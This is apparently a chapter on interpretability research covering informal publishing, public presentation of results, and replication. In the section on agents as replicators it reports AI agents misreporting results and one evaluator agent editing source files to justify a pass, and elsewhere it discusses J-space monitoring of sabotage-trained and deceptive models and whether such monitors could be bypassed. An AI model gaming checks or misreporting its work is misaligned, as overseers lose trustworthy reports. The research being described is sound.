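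Chris Olah helped write that announcement. Later in 2021, his team at Anthropic started the Transformer Circuits Thread, which kept Distill's web format. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used the format to let readers browse all the features they had found, so a sceptic could check more than the examples in the figures.

The team also posts collections of short notes called Circuits Updates. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) asked readers to treat the notes as they would someone "sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting". Some notes described work the team planned to publish properly, and others made points too small for a paper. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still made the same request.

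Other researchers mostly used LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about risks from AI, and the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research. Anyone can comment on a LessWrong post, and authors can revise their posts at any time.

### Comments alongside the paper

Anthropic also followed Distill in publishing discussion next to an article. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), on the Transformer Circuits Thread, used tiny networks to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Before publication, the team invited outside researchers to comment, and people at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reran some of the main experiments. They wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so their matching results could not have come from a bug in Anthropic's code.

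Some of the comments added new findings. Redwood Research found that the results were quite different with other activation functions (the simple formulas that determine a neuron's output). Tom McGrath at DeepMind solved the smallest case exactly and found a type of solution the original team hadn't known was possible there. After publication, readers also pointed out connections to earlier research. The team listed these but said it didn't understand that research well enough to review it.

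In one of the later comments on the same page, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the company Conjecture reported that a sparse autoencoder had recovered the features of an artificial dataset almost perfectly. They also reported that their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. A journal might well have asked them to wait for a clearer result, but Anthropic was already building on the idea by May 2023.

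This process had two advantages that most papers lack. The experiments were small enough to rerun quickly, and the first commenters had already discussed the results with the authors. The replications are good evidence that the basic results were correct, but weaker evidence about whether a critic with no connection to Anthropic would have been invited.

### Ghost grads

A training trick from early 2024 is a useful test case for informal publishing, because the team that proposed it publicly changed its mind while other people kept using it. Some features in an SAE's dictionary stop activating during training. These dead features waste computation and can make up more than half of a very large SAE. Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed the trick as a remedy in Anthropic's January *Circuits Updates* (2024), in a note titled "Ghost Grads: An improvement on resampling".

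Resampling, the older remedy, gives dead features new weights partway through training. Ghost grads instead adds a term to the training objective that pushes dead features towards whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Jermyn and Templeton reported that this worked significantly better and often left no dead features, although it roughly doubled the computation.

Joseph Bloom adopted ghost grads within about a week. On 2 February, Bloom released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small in a LessWrong post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, and gave ghost grads much of the credit for cutting training from about 20 hours to 3. By the next day, a reader had found a mistake in the code. A dead feature has a negative input, and ghost grads applies an exponential function to that input to provide a signal for which way to adjust it. Bloom's code set every negative input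 to 0 before applying the exponential, so the result was always 1 and provided no such signal. Bloom ran more tests, found that the later layers had few dead features because the new dictionaries were smaller, and corrected the post. A correct version of ghost grads reduced dead features further.

In the *Circuits Updates* for February 2024, Tom Conerly reported a different bug in Anthropic's code, which had treated every feature as dead at the start of training. Surprisingly, the bug had improved the results. Conerly also stated the team's confidence more clearly, saying that ghost grads was a big improvement on one-layer models but that early tests on larger models showed little difference.

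A month later, the team reported in the *Circuits Updates* for March 2024 that several of its earlier improvements no longer helped much, because it had since fixed bugs and changed other parts of training. The two older notes now include notices with a link to that update for the team's changed views on ghost grads. In a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team said it used neither ghost grads nor resampling, since fewer than 1% of its features were dead by the end of training. A conference paper submitted in January would probably still have been under review when the March update came out.

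The correction did not travel as well as the claim. Later papers used the note in several ways:

- OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) introduced a similar method that added only about 10% to the computation.
- *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared training with and without a modified version. The modified version gave fewer dead features and better scores, so it became the paper's default.
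- *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) combined a variant of ghost grads with other training settings from Anthropic.
- *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) lists the note under its original title, about a year after Anthropic revised its view.

None of these papers is necessarily wrong. A method can stop helping in one laboratory's set-up and still help in another's, and citing a title doesn't mean endorsing it. In the first two papers, other people tested and improved an idea from an informal note, as its authors had hoped. But anyone who reads only a reference list will see ghost grads described as "an improvement on resampling", and will have to follow the link to learn that the team changed its mind.

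### The case for posting early, and the case against

A reader gave Bloom's post a useful correction overnight, faster than any journal could have. The reader could see the mistake only because Bloom had released the training code. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the bug in Anthropic's version this way.

Researchers can also use informal posts to publish negative results. The February update reported that the tanh penalty had failed. In January, the team had described trying to find features in very simple networks that recognise handwritten digits, which it had expected to be easier than studying language models. The features it found looked like templates for different ways of drawing each digit, but the team couldn't rule out that they were just clusters of similar images. Researchers who plan to try the same thing can save weeks by reading a note like that, which few authors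 would turn into a full paper.

A laboratory can also respond quickly to outside work. Nanda replicated *Towards Monosemanticity* after it came out and found that the features that almost never activated had encoder weights pointing in nearly the same direction, even in SAEs trained from different seeds. Four months after the original paper, Anthropic offered an explanation. These features put almost all their weight on a few neurons that are weakly active on every input, probably because training had suppressed the features before they came to represent anything useful.

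The most serious objection concerns work on closed models. When Anthropic publishes a finding about Claude, outsiders can't inspect the model to check it. They can only test the method on other models, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* did with Anthropic's circuit-tracing method on GPT-2 small. A successful test supports the method, but not any particular claim about Claude. Missing code causes a milder version of the problem. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* came with its own code because Conjecture's was proprietary. Peer review would solve neither problem, because reviewers can't inspect a closed model either.

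Attention is also unequal. A reader found Bloom's bug within a day, but Bloom had well-known mentors and was releasing something many people wanted to use. A careful post by an unknown author may get no comments, and the author can't tell whether readers found no mistakes or never looked. Potts's complaint that criticism of SAEs was neglected also suggests that attention is unequal. Conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers at least guarantee that a few people will read an unknown author's work.

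Forum posts also tend to have weaker links to academic research. Before publication, an NLP reviewer might have spotted the rediscoveries that Saphra and Wiegreffe list. Readers told Anthropic about earlier research on superposition after publication, but authors can't count on that happening.

The record of peer review is mixed too. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and their methods had made the results impossible to compare directly. But the conference versions of the paper on SAEs in random transformers and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* made narrower claims than their preprints. Reviewers may have asked for those changes, or the authors may have responded to public criticism.

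### Reviewing that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues want to combine the speed of forums with some of the order of academic publishing. They point out that much of what experts know about a paper is outside it, in forum comments, chat servers, social media threads and private messages, where newcomers can't easily find it and where it may disappear. For example, one LessWrong commenter tested the Mary circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The commenter wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers, and a reader of the original paper would probably never see them.

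Their proposed platform would let researchers post critiques, replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, linked to the claims they concern. Others could comment on a single graph or continue an abandoned experiment. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and could revise them as the evidence changed. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that rest on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. Such a system could have warned everyone using ghost grads in March 2024, instead of relying on them to revisit an old page.

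Lan and colleagues see the platform as a supplement to peer review. They acknowledge that checking other people's work currently earns little prestige, so they propose giving each user a public record of reviews, replications and small corrections, much like programmers' records of their contributions to shared code. Reviewers could stay anonymous. To limit spam, readers could choose to see only comments from verified experts, though this could also hide good criticism by outsiders.

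The biggest obstacle is that the platform has no users yet and would be of little use without them. Lan and colleagues also leave open who would govern it, how anyone would enforce its guidelines, and how to check claims about the largest models, which cost too much to test thoroughly. Distill's history is somewhat encouraging because its reviewers worked hard when their comments counted as contributions. But it also shows the risk of relying on volunteers, and Distill published few articles. As a more modest start, authors could keep a list of known replications and corrections at the top of each paper's web page.

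### Writing a useful label

Labels work better when they are specific. The lab-meeting request has applied to every Circuits Update for years, so it doesn't help readers tell a well-tested note from a guess. Some individual notes are labelled better. In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers listed features they had found in an eight-layer model and compared their feature labels to "a biologist's field notes". They said that their confidence was moderate, and that the list was not a random sample because they had been looking for safety-relevant features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) has "informal note" directly under its title.

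A good label for a preliminary finding has four parts: the claim, the level of evidence, the checks the author hasn't run, and what would change the author's mind. Here is one for an invented finding about the Mary sentence:

> **Preliminary (two weeks of work, last updated 3 March)** We claim that GPT-2 small has an SAE feature that detects a repeated name, and that the model uses it to avoid giving that name as the answer. The feature was active on 183 of 200 new Mary sentences, and on 6 of 200 sentences with three different names. Setting it to zero reduced the score gap between the two names by 22% on average. We are fairly confident that the feature detects repeated names in these sentences. We are less sure that the model uses it, because we tried only one kind of ablation. We have not removed other features for comparison, trained a second SAE with a different seed, or tried other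 templates or models. If removing random features that are equally active reduces the gap by a similar amount, we will withdraw the claim that the model uses this one.

The evidence line separates the claim that the feature is present from the stronger claim that the model uses it. Other researchers can run the checks listed as missing, and the last line commits the authors to a test they could fail. Writing the label takes about ten minutes, since the authors already know which checks they skipped.

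The title needs as much care as the label because other papers copy it into their reference lists. If the second claim failed, "A possible repeated-name feature in GPT-2 small" would still be accurate, but "How GPT-2 avoids repeating names" would not. Authors who find an error should say so on the original page, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) did for a mistake in its January notes. They should also keep the same web address so that old citations lead to the correction.

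## Presenting results to the public

A careful label in a paper may not reach most of the public, who hear about interpretability results through company announcements, demonstrations or news stories that leave out most of the paper. The best-known case began with a single feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024.

### Golden Gate Claude

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model. The largest had about 34 million features, though roughly 65% of them never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Among the rest was a feature whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations included some on other bridges and tourist attractions. The feature also responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in other languages and in pictures,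 although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

To amplify the bridge feature, the team fixed its strength at ten times its maximum. If the feature's normal strength on some input is f, its maximum is m and its direction is d, this changes the activation x to

x′ = x + (10m − f)d.

When a question is unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature is barely active, so this change gives the model a push ten times as large as the feature's strongest normal one. With the change, the model claimed to be the bridge.

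Anthropic put a version of the altered model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that, when asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) called the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird".

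The demonstration is good evidence that researchers can use this feature to control one behaviour. A random change of the same size would be very unlikely to make the model talk about this bridge. The demonstration is weaker evidence about what the feature does in normal use, because the team set it far outside its usual range.

Anthropic also called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with prompting and fine-tuning. The method does differ from both, since nobody wrote an instruction or retrained the model. But a change is precise only if it affects little else. The post includes no measurement of other effects, and the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* on the same research is more cautious and describes very precise changes as something researchers might manage in future. Templeton and colleagues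 wrote that they had not rigorously compared their features with other ways of steering, and *AxBench* later found that prompting worked better.

One working feature also doesn't show that the list of features is complete. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature, and that finding the rest with their current method would take far more computation than it took to train Claude.

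### From the paper to the press

Anthropic announced the research in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, calling it "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". The announcement includes most of the main caveats, but only near the end, and one contradicts an earlier passage. Anthropic first argues that because changing the features changes behaviour, they are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. The later statement, which fits the evidence better, is that knowing the representations doesn't tell researchers how the model uses them, and that they still need to find the circuits.

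News outlets handled the "first ever" claim differently. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) presented it as the company's own description. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* described the research as very early. It attributed the claim to the paper, but the quoted words are from the opening of the announcement. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Researchers announce breakthrough in AI audit capabilities* (2024) stated the claim as fact.

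That last headline also misdescribed the research as an audit, which has to find problems reliably. Templeton and colleagues had written that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They had found features related to deception, bias and biological weapons, but they warned readers not to infer much from their existence. For example, a model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar.

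### Casper's assessment

Stephen Casper published ten predictions about the paper 16 days before it came out. In *EIS XIII* (2024), a sequel to the series described earlier, he praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but judged that it had fulfilled only three of his ten predictions and fallen short of his expectations.

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction it fulfilled and −p for each one it didn't, where p was the probability he had assigned. The total equals the number fulfilled minus the number he expected. The paper scored −0.74 because it fulfilled 3 predictions and he had expected 3.74. This shortfall is small and matters less than which results were missing. The team had not shown that SAEs could compete with other methods on a practical task, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour. Casper thought the paper relied on hand-picked examples and ignored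 earlier work on interpretability illusions, including the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. He was starting to wonder whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

Some readers found this too harsh. One replied that it was important to know whether SAEs work on large models, and that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment. Another asked why steering didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that a fair test would fix a list of edits in advance, then compare SAEs with the many other ways of making those edits. He conceded that the comparison would be difficult because an SAE takes a lot of computation before anyone can make the first edit.

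Manifold hosted a prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no". Eight is a high bar, so researchers could have made progress without reaching it, but the outcome suggests that Casper had not simply asked for results that were about to arrive.

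### Tracing the thoughts, 2025

Anthropic's next major announcement, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, presented the attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues. Anthropic described the findings as "significant progress" towards understanding AI systems and making sure they are reliable. In the next paragraph of the announcement, it stated that even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools.

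Those limitations match the paper, but the paragraph leaves out that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of prompts. Without that figure, a reader could take "a fraction of the computation" to mean that the method gives a partial explanation every time.

Anthropic also told the public that Claude plans what it will say many words ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they studied, so "sometimes plans ahead" would have been more accurate. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* repeated the warning that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Its full headline adds that the model "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies".

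### The workspace paper, 2026

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduced a way to turn activations into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, their "Jacobian lens" estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's chance of producing that word, now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The lens can then take a new activation and give a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce. The team uses the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that these words describe.

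When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers "8", and "spider" appears in the J-space while it works out the answer. When the team replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". The team compared the J-space with the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists think makes information consciously accessible in the brain.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarised the research for the public. Anthropic published the paper with invited reviews by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, titled *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). These reviews make the public claims easier to check.

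| What Anthropic announced | What the paper or a reviewer adds |
|---|---|
| The lens shows what Claude is "thinking but not saying" | It can only name concepts that are single tokens. At some positions the top words make no sense, and the team hasn't measured this systematically. |
| When Claude fails to suppress a thought, "damn" and "failure" often appear, "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse" | Such words appeared in over 80% of trials, but the team calls this interpretation speculative, because the instruction to suppress the thought might be enough to produce them. |
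| The goal of a model trained to sabotage code was "evident in the J-space" | Nanda was not particularly impressed by this result, because he suspects that this kind of misalignment is easy to detect. |
| The lens may catch safety problems that other monitoring misses | The team does not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, since a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it. Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives. |

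Anthropic mentioned the single-token limit near the end of its announcement, and it stated twice that the experiments don't show whether Claude has experiences. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported early on that Anthropic hadn't shown that Claude feels anything. But it also quoted the company's video, "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us", without any of the limits in the table. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI monitor needs those limits more than the caveat about feelings.

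Much of the coverage was about consciousness. The Washington Examiner's *AI-model Claude has 'internal neural patterns': Anthropic* called the discovery a new frontier in the consciousness debate, and a blogger joked in *J-Space* (2026) that Anthropic had read Claude's mind "again", this time with headlines about consciousness. Anthropic had encouraged this. Its paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, by Axios' count, although its authors take no position on subjective experience.

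In his commentary, Nanda separated four claims that the coverage mostly treated as one. He was convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps and that the lens is a good way to read it. He was somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice. He declined to judge the comparison with a global workspace, which he found the least interesting of the four.

### Forecasts

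Researchers can test a finding with an experiment, but they cannot test a forecast about the whole field that way, even if its author cites many experiments. In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have a reliable tool, which he compared to an MRI scan, for diagnosing problems in advanced AI. He also set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Readers can easily mistake this goal for his forecast, which allowed several more years. Amodei argued that AI might become extremely powerful before interpretability was ready, so he wanted more people to work on it.

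A month later, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to this kind of optimism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They pointed to methods that had attracted excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps and SAEs. They also argued that large models are complex systems that may never be reducible to a short account of their parts, and they preferred to start from patterns spread across many neurons. Their history of disappointments is largely accurate, but it doesn't show that later methods will fail. Both essays also favour their writers' own work, since Amodei runs a company with a large interpretability team and Hendrycks helped develop the alternative.

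Nanda has taken a position between them. In May 2025 he argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, but was still worth having as one safeguard among several. He took the same view of the Jacobian lens in his 2026 commentary, expecting it to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses when auditing Google's Gemini models, but not to flag everything important. He added that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar". If he is right, Anthropic was still far from its 2027 goal in mid-2026.

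### What vivid demonstrations are worth

Golden Gate Claude gave many people their first concrete idea of what a feature is, which few could have got from the paper. Demonstrations also help teams recruit. Templeton and colleagues ended their paper with an appeal for applicants to their team of 18, and a commenter on *EIS XIII* thought eye-catching results were important for building excitement about the field. Excitement presumably helps with funding too. Another commenter argued that hype attracts the critics who find a method's flaws.

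Publicity about interpretability research may lead people to trust oversight that doesn't exist yet. According to a reader quoted in *EIS XIII*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that AI models were no longer black boxes because "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". A letter to President Biden made a similar claim. Casper thought that Anthropic's publicity for its earlier work had contributed to the error. Others blamed only Andreessen Horowitz, since Anthropic had never said that interpretability was solved. Two people involved with the letter to Biden later admitted that the claim was false.

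The firm was responsible for its own false statement. But it had an interest in avoiding regulation, and a company can expect readers with a stake in the matter to quote its strongest sentence without the caveats. Anthropic could have added one line to the page without making the demonstration less appealing: "This shows that we can change one behaviour, not that we can detect dangerous ones."

### Checking a public claim

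Readers can check most claims of this kind in under an hour. In the 2026 announcement, for example, Anthropic reported that a new training technique had made a model more honest, and that "through the J-lens, we could see why".

1. **Find the original wording.** Anthropic's explanation is that words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in the J-space after training. It concludes that training the model in what to say "has shaped what it thinks".
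2. **Find the experiment.** Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking for any reflection, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive.
3. **Look for the numbers.** On a scale where 1 is the most dishonest, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on the faked bugs and from 0.38 to 0.05 on the role-plays.
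4. **Check whether the evidence supports the explanation.** The team removed the patterns for ethics-related words from both the original and the trained model. On the faked bugs, the gap between the two models shrank from 0.18 to 0.03, so those patterns account for most of the improvement. On the role-plays it only shrank from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the gap remained.
5. **Read someone who didn't write it.** Nanda called the technique "very cool" but thought it provided little evidence for the paper's main claims, because other theories of how models work could have suggested the same training.
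6. **Rewrite the claim.** "Training Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles made it more honest in two tests, even when nobody asked it to reflect. Ethics-related patterns in the J-space account for most of the improvement in one test and a smaller part in the other."

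## Replicating a published result

Finding out whether a paper is right requires someone to repeat the experiments, which takes more work than checking whether an announcement matches the paper. Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data, while replication means testing the same claim with newly designed or independent experiments. In practice there are four steps, and each tests more than the one before.

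| Step | What success means | What failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code | The reported numbers do come from that code | A file is missing, the software has changed, or a number is wrong |
| Rebuild the experiment from its description | A bug in the original code doesn't explain the result | The paper leaves out a detail that matters, or the replicator made a mistake |
| Vary the prompts and models | The finding holds more widely than the authors showed | The claim is too broad, though it may still hold in the original setting |
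| Test a prediction on which rival explanations disagree | The evidence favours this explanation over those rivals | The explanation is wrong or incomplete, if the test was sound |

A result can pass the first three steps and still come with the wrong explanation. This happened with a family of very small networks.

### Two explanations of one small network

The networks learned group multiplication. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Each network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so researchers can check every answer.

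Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the network with matrices, which are grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing the two reorderings in sequence. Such an assignment is a representation of the group. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

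score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹).

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the main network's 4-by-4 matrices, the score is the number of objects that c puts in the right place, minus one. The correct answer scores 4, and wrong answers score at most 2 because it is impossible to misplace exactly one object.

The evidence looked strong. Scores of this form, from two representations, explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the product of the two matrices from the hidden neurons almost exactly. Removing that product made the network perform worse than random guessing, while removing the separate matrices for a and b from the neurons changed nothing. The team also found signs of the same algorithm in seven groups and two types of network.

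Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that nearly every neuron responded identically to all the reorderings within a family, such as the 24 that move the first object to fifth place. Mathematicians call these families cosets.

For example, one neuron checks whether the object in first place ends up in fifth. The first reordering moves that object to place A, and the second moves whatever is in place B to fifth. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on A, and the opposite number for B, so the two inputs cancel if A and B are the same place. If they differ, either this neuron or a partner with reversed signs becomes active. With 25 such checks, one for each combination of object and final place, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

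Stander and colleagues also found that the outputs correlated with the matrix score, but they explained the correlation differently. Every reordering gets a "yes" on exactly five of the 25 checks, one for each object. The number of checks on which an answer and the correct one both get a "yes" equals the number of objects in the right place, which is the matrix score plus one. Both accounts therefore predict much the same outputs. The team could not find the lookup tables or the matrix multiplication, except for the simplest representation, which records only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps.

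They then ran causal tests on 128 networks. If the neurons work by cancelling their inputs, reversing the sign of both inputs should not reduce accuracy, but reversing only one should destroy it. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with only one. Normally a neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative. When the team made neurons output the absolute value instead, so that one neuron could detect a mismatch in either direction, the network's error fell further. They argued that the matrix account didn't predict this.

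### Testing an explanation where it has to be false

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated those causal tests on networks that could not be using cosets. They trained the networks to add numbers on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller groups from which to build useful cosets. The results still followed the same pattern.

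| Change to the network | Accuracy on reorderings | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Use absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

The clock networks served as a null model. They had no cosets but passed the same causal tests, so passing did little to support the coset account, although failing a test would have counted against it.

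Wu and colleagues then found that the neurons rely on a small set of vectors (lists of numbers), and that multiplying by any reordering's matrix only rearranges these vectors. The 4-by-4 matrices need five vectors, and a complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. This structure explains both earlier observations. The neurons' weights come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and they are constant on cosets because all the reorderings that take one vector to another form a coset.

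Both earlier teams were therefore right about individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network carries out the multiplication step. Stander and colleagues had not identified which values the neurons need for the network to answer correctly. The new account also explained why networks learn one set of 4-by-4 matrices much more often than another of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The more common set needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

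To verify their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a guarantee of accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the correct answer leads the runner-up. It then calculates how much of that lead the real network could lose by differing from the idealised one. If the lead is 10 points and the real network can lose at most 6, the real network must be right, but if it could lose 12, the program can't guarantee that its answer is correct.

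Running such a small network on all 14,400 inputs measures its accuracy directly, so a guarantee of accuracy is evidence of understanding only if it takes less work. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for roughly half. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing pairs of vectors, so the new explanation is incomplete too.

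A similar program based on the coset account never guaranteed more than 0%. This result is only weak evidence against the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they admit they may have been too pessimistic. The high guarantees are much stronger evidence for the new account.

Both earlier papers had passed peer review at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers could hardly have settled the dispute by reading them, because most of the measurements were sound and fitted either account. Settling it took a separate research project, with new networks and a new explanation. The teams were not hostile to each other. Stander and colleagues discussed the work with Chughtai, and they thank Nanda, whose paper they were criticising, for telling them not to hold back.

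Wu and colleagues compared the two accounts directly and proved that if a neuron's weights have both reported properties, they must have the structure described in their paper. Lan and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the accounts incomparable.

### Who does the checking

Anyone with a graphics processor can train these networks, but replicating most results takes more than that. Outsiders often have to rebuild a laboratory's tools first, as Goodfire did with Anthropic's circuit-tracing method. In August 2025, researchers from several organisations, including Anthropic, published a joint report on attribution graphs that extended the method to open models. Anthropic's involvement makes this a less independent check than Goodfire's. According to Lan and colleagues, Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place.

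Outsiders can't do much of this on closed models such as Claude. If they look for the same mechanism in an open model and don't find it, the reason may be that Claude works differently. They can test predictions about Claude's behaviour with prompts alone, but two explanations can predict the same behaviour, as the group networks show.

Few researchers have much reason to check published results, even on open models. Checking earns little prestige and competes with deadlines for new papers, as Lan and colleagues note in arguing for continuous reviewing. The paper that reconciled the group accounts had four authors, three of whom had no institutional affiliation, and grants paid for some of the work.

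The group dispute also suggests a bias in which replications get published. Stander and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each had a new explanation. A team that had repeated the original experiments and agreed with everything would have had much less to publish. Published replications may therefore make results look less reliable than they are.

### Agents as replicators

AI agents don't need credit for checking results. *The Story is Not the Science*, from February 2026, introduced MechEvalAgent, a group of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code that read a project's documents, run its code and fill in a checklist. One agent tries to repeat the results from the plan and the code without seeing the report, so it can't copy the report's conclusions.

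The team tried it on 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had replicated a known result, in another ten an agent had explored an open question, and human researchers had written the other ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check on whether the plan, results and conclusions were consistent. These figures overstate the problems, because one check fails a project for redundant code, and a project counted as failing a check if it failed in any of three runs.

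Some failures were more serious. One published repository contained a notebook that wouldn't open, and another lacked the code for two experiments described in the paper. None of the 20 agent-run projects passed the check for error bars or significance tests, while six of the ten human projects did. In one agent's project, removing the circuit it had found did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

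The most worrying case was a replication of the Mary circuit. The agent's circuit kept −4.2% of the model's score gap between the two names, meaning that it slightly preferred the wrong name on average. The published circuit kept 87%. Yet the agent reported that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, a contradiction that MechEvalAgent caught. The team suspects that agents make such errors because they have memorised the published work, which would make their replications of famous results poor independent evidence.

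Three authors also reviewed the projects by hand, one person per project. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems they found, plus 51 they had missed, though some of the 51 came from reading the checklist differently. It failed to catch, for example, that an agent had reported a score from one task as an average over several. The human reviews took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's.

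In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes broke its instructions by editing the source files to justify a pass, and sometimes played down negative evidence. The team tightened its instructions and restricted its access to files. Its test of generality is lenient because the agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset, and one working example is enough to pass.

Wang, Fang and colleagues set a harder task in *Mechanist* (August 2026). They gave their own system, also called Mechanist, and two others a claim from each of 16 recent papers, but no access to the papers or the original code. The agents had to design their own experiments, so this was replication and not just reproduction. Human experts gave Mechanist 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. It scored higher than Claude Code on all four, partly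 because of its better knowledge of the field's methods. For example, it tuned the strength of an intervention on separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed value. On safety papers, Mechanist scored only 67.4%.

These scores measure procedure, such as whether an agent kept its training and test data separate and tested causal claims with real interventions. They do not measure how many of the 16 claims held up. One criterion favours results that agree with the original paper, unless the agent has a plausible explanation for the difference.

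A better test would mix true claims with false ones and count how often the agent confirms each kind. Suppose half the claims are false and the agent confirms 90% of the true ones. If it also confirms half of the false ones because it expects published claims to be right, a claim it confirms has a 64% chance of being true, up from 50% before the test. If it confirms only 10% of the false ones, that chance is 90%.

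### Cheaper checks or more doubtful findings

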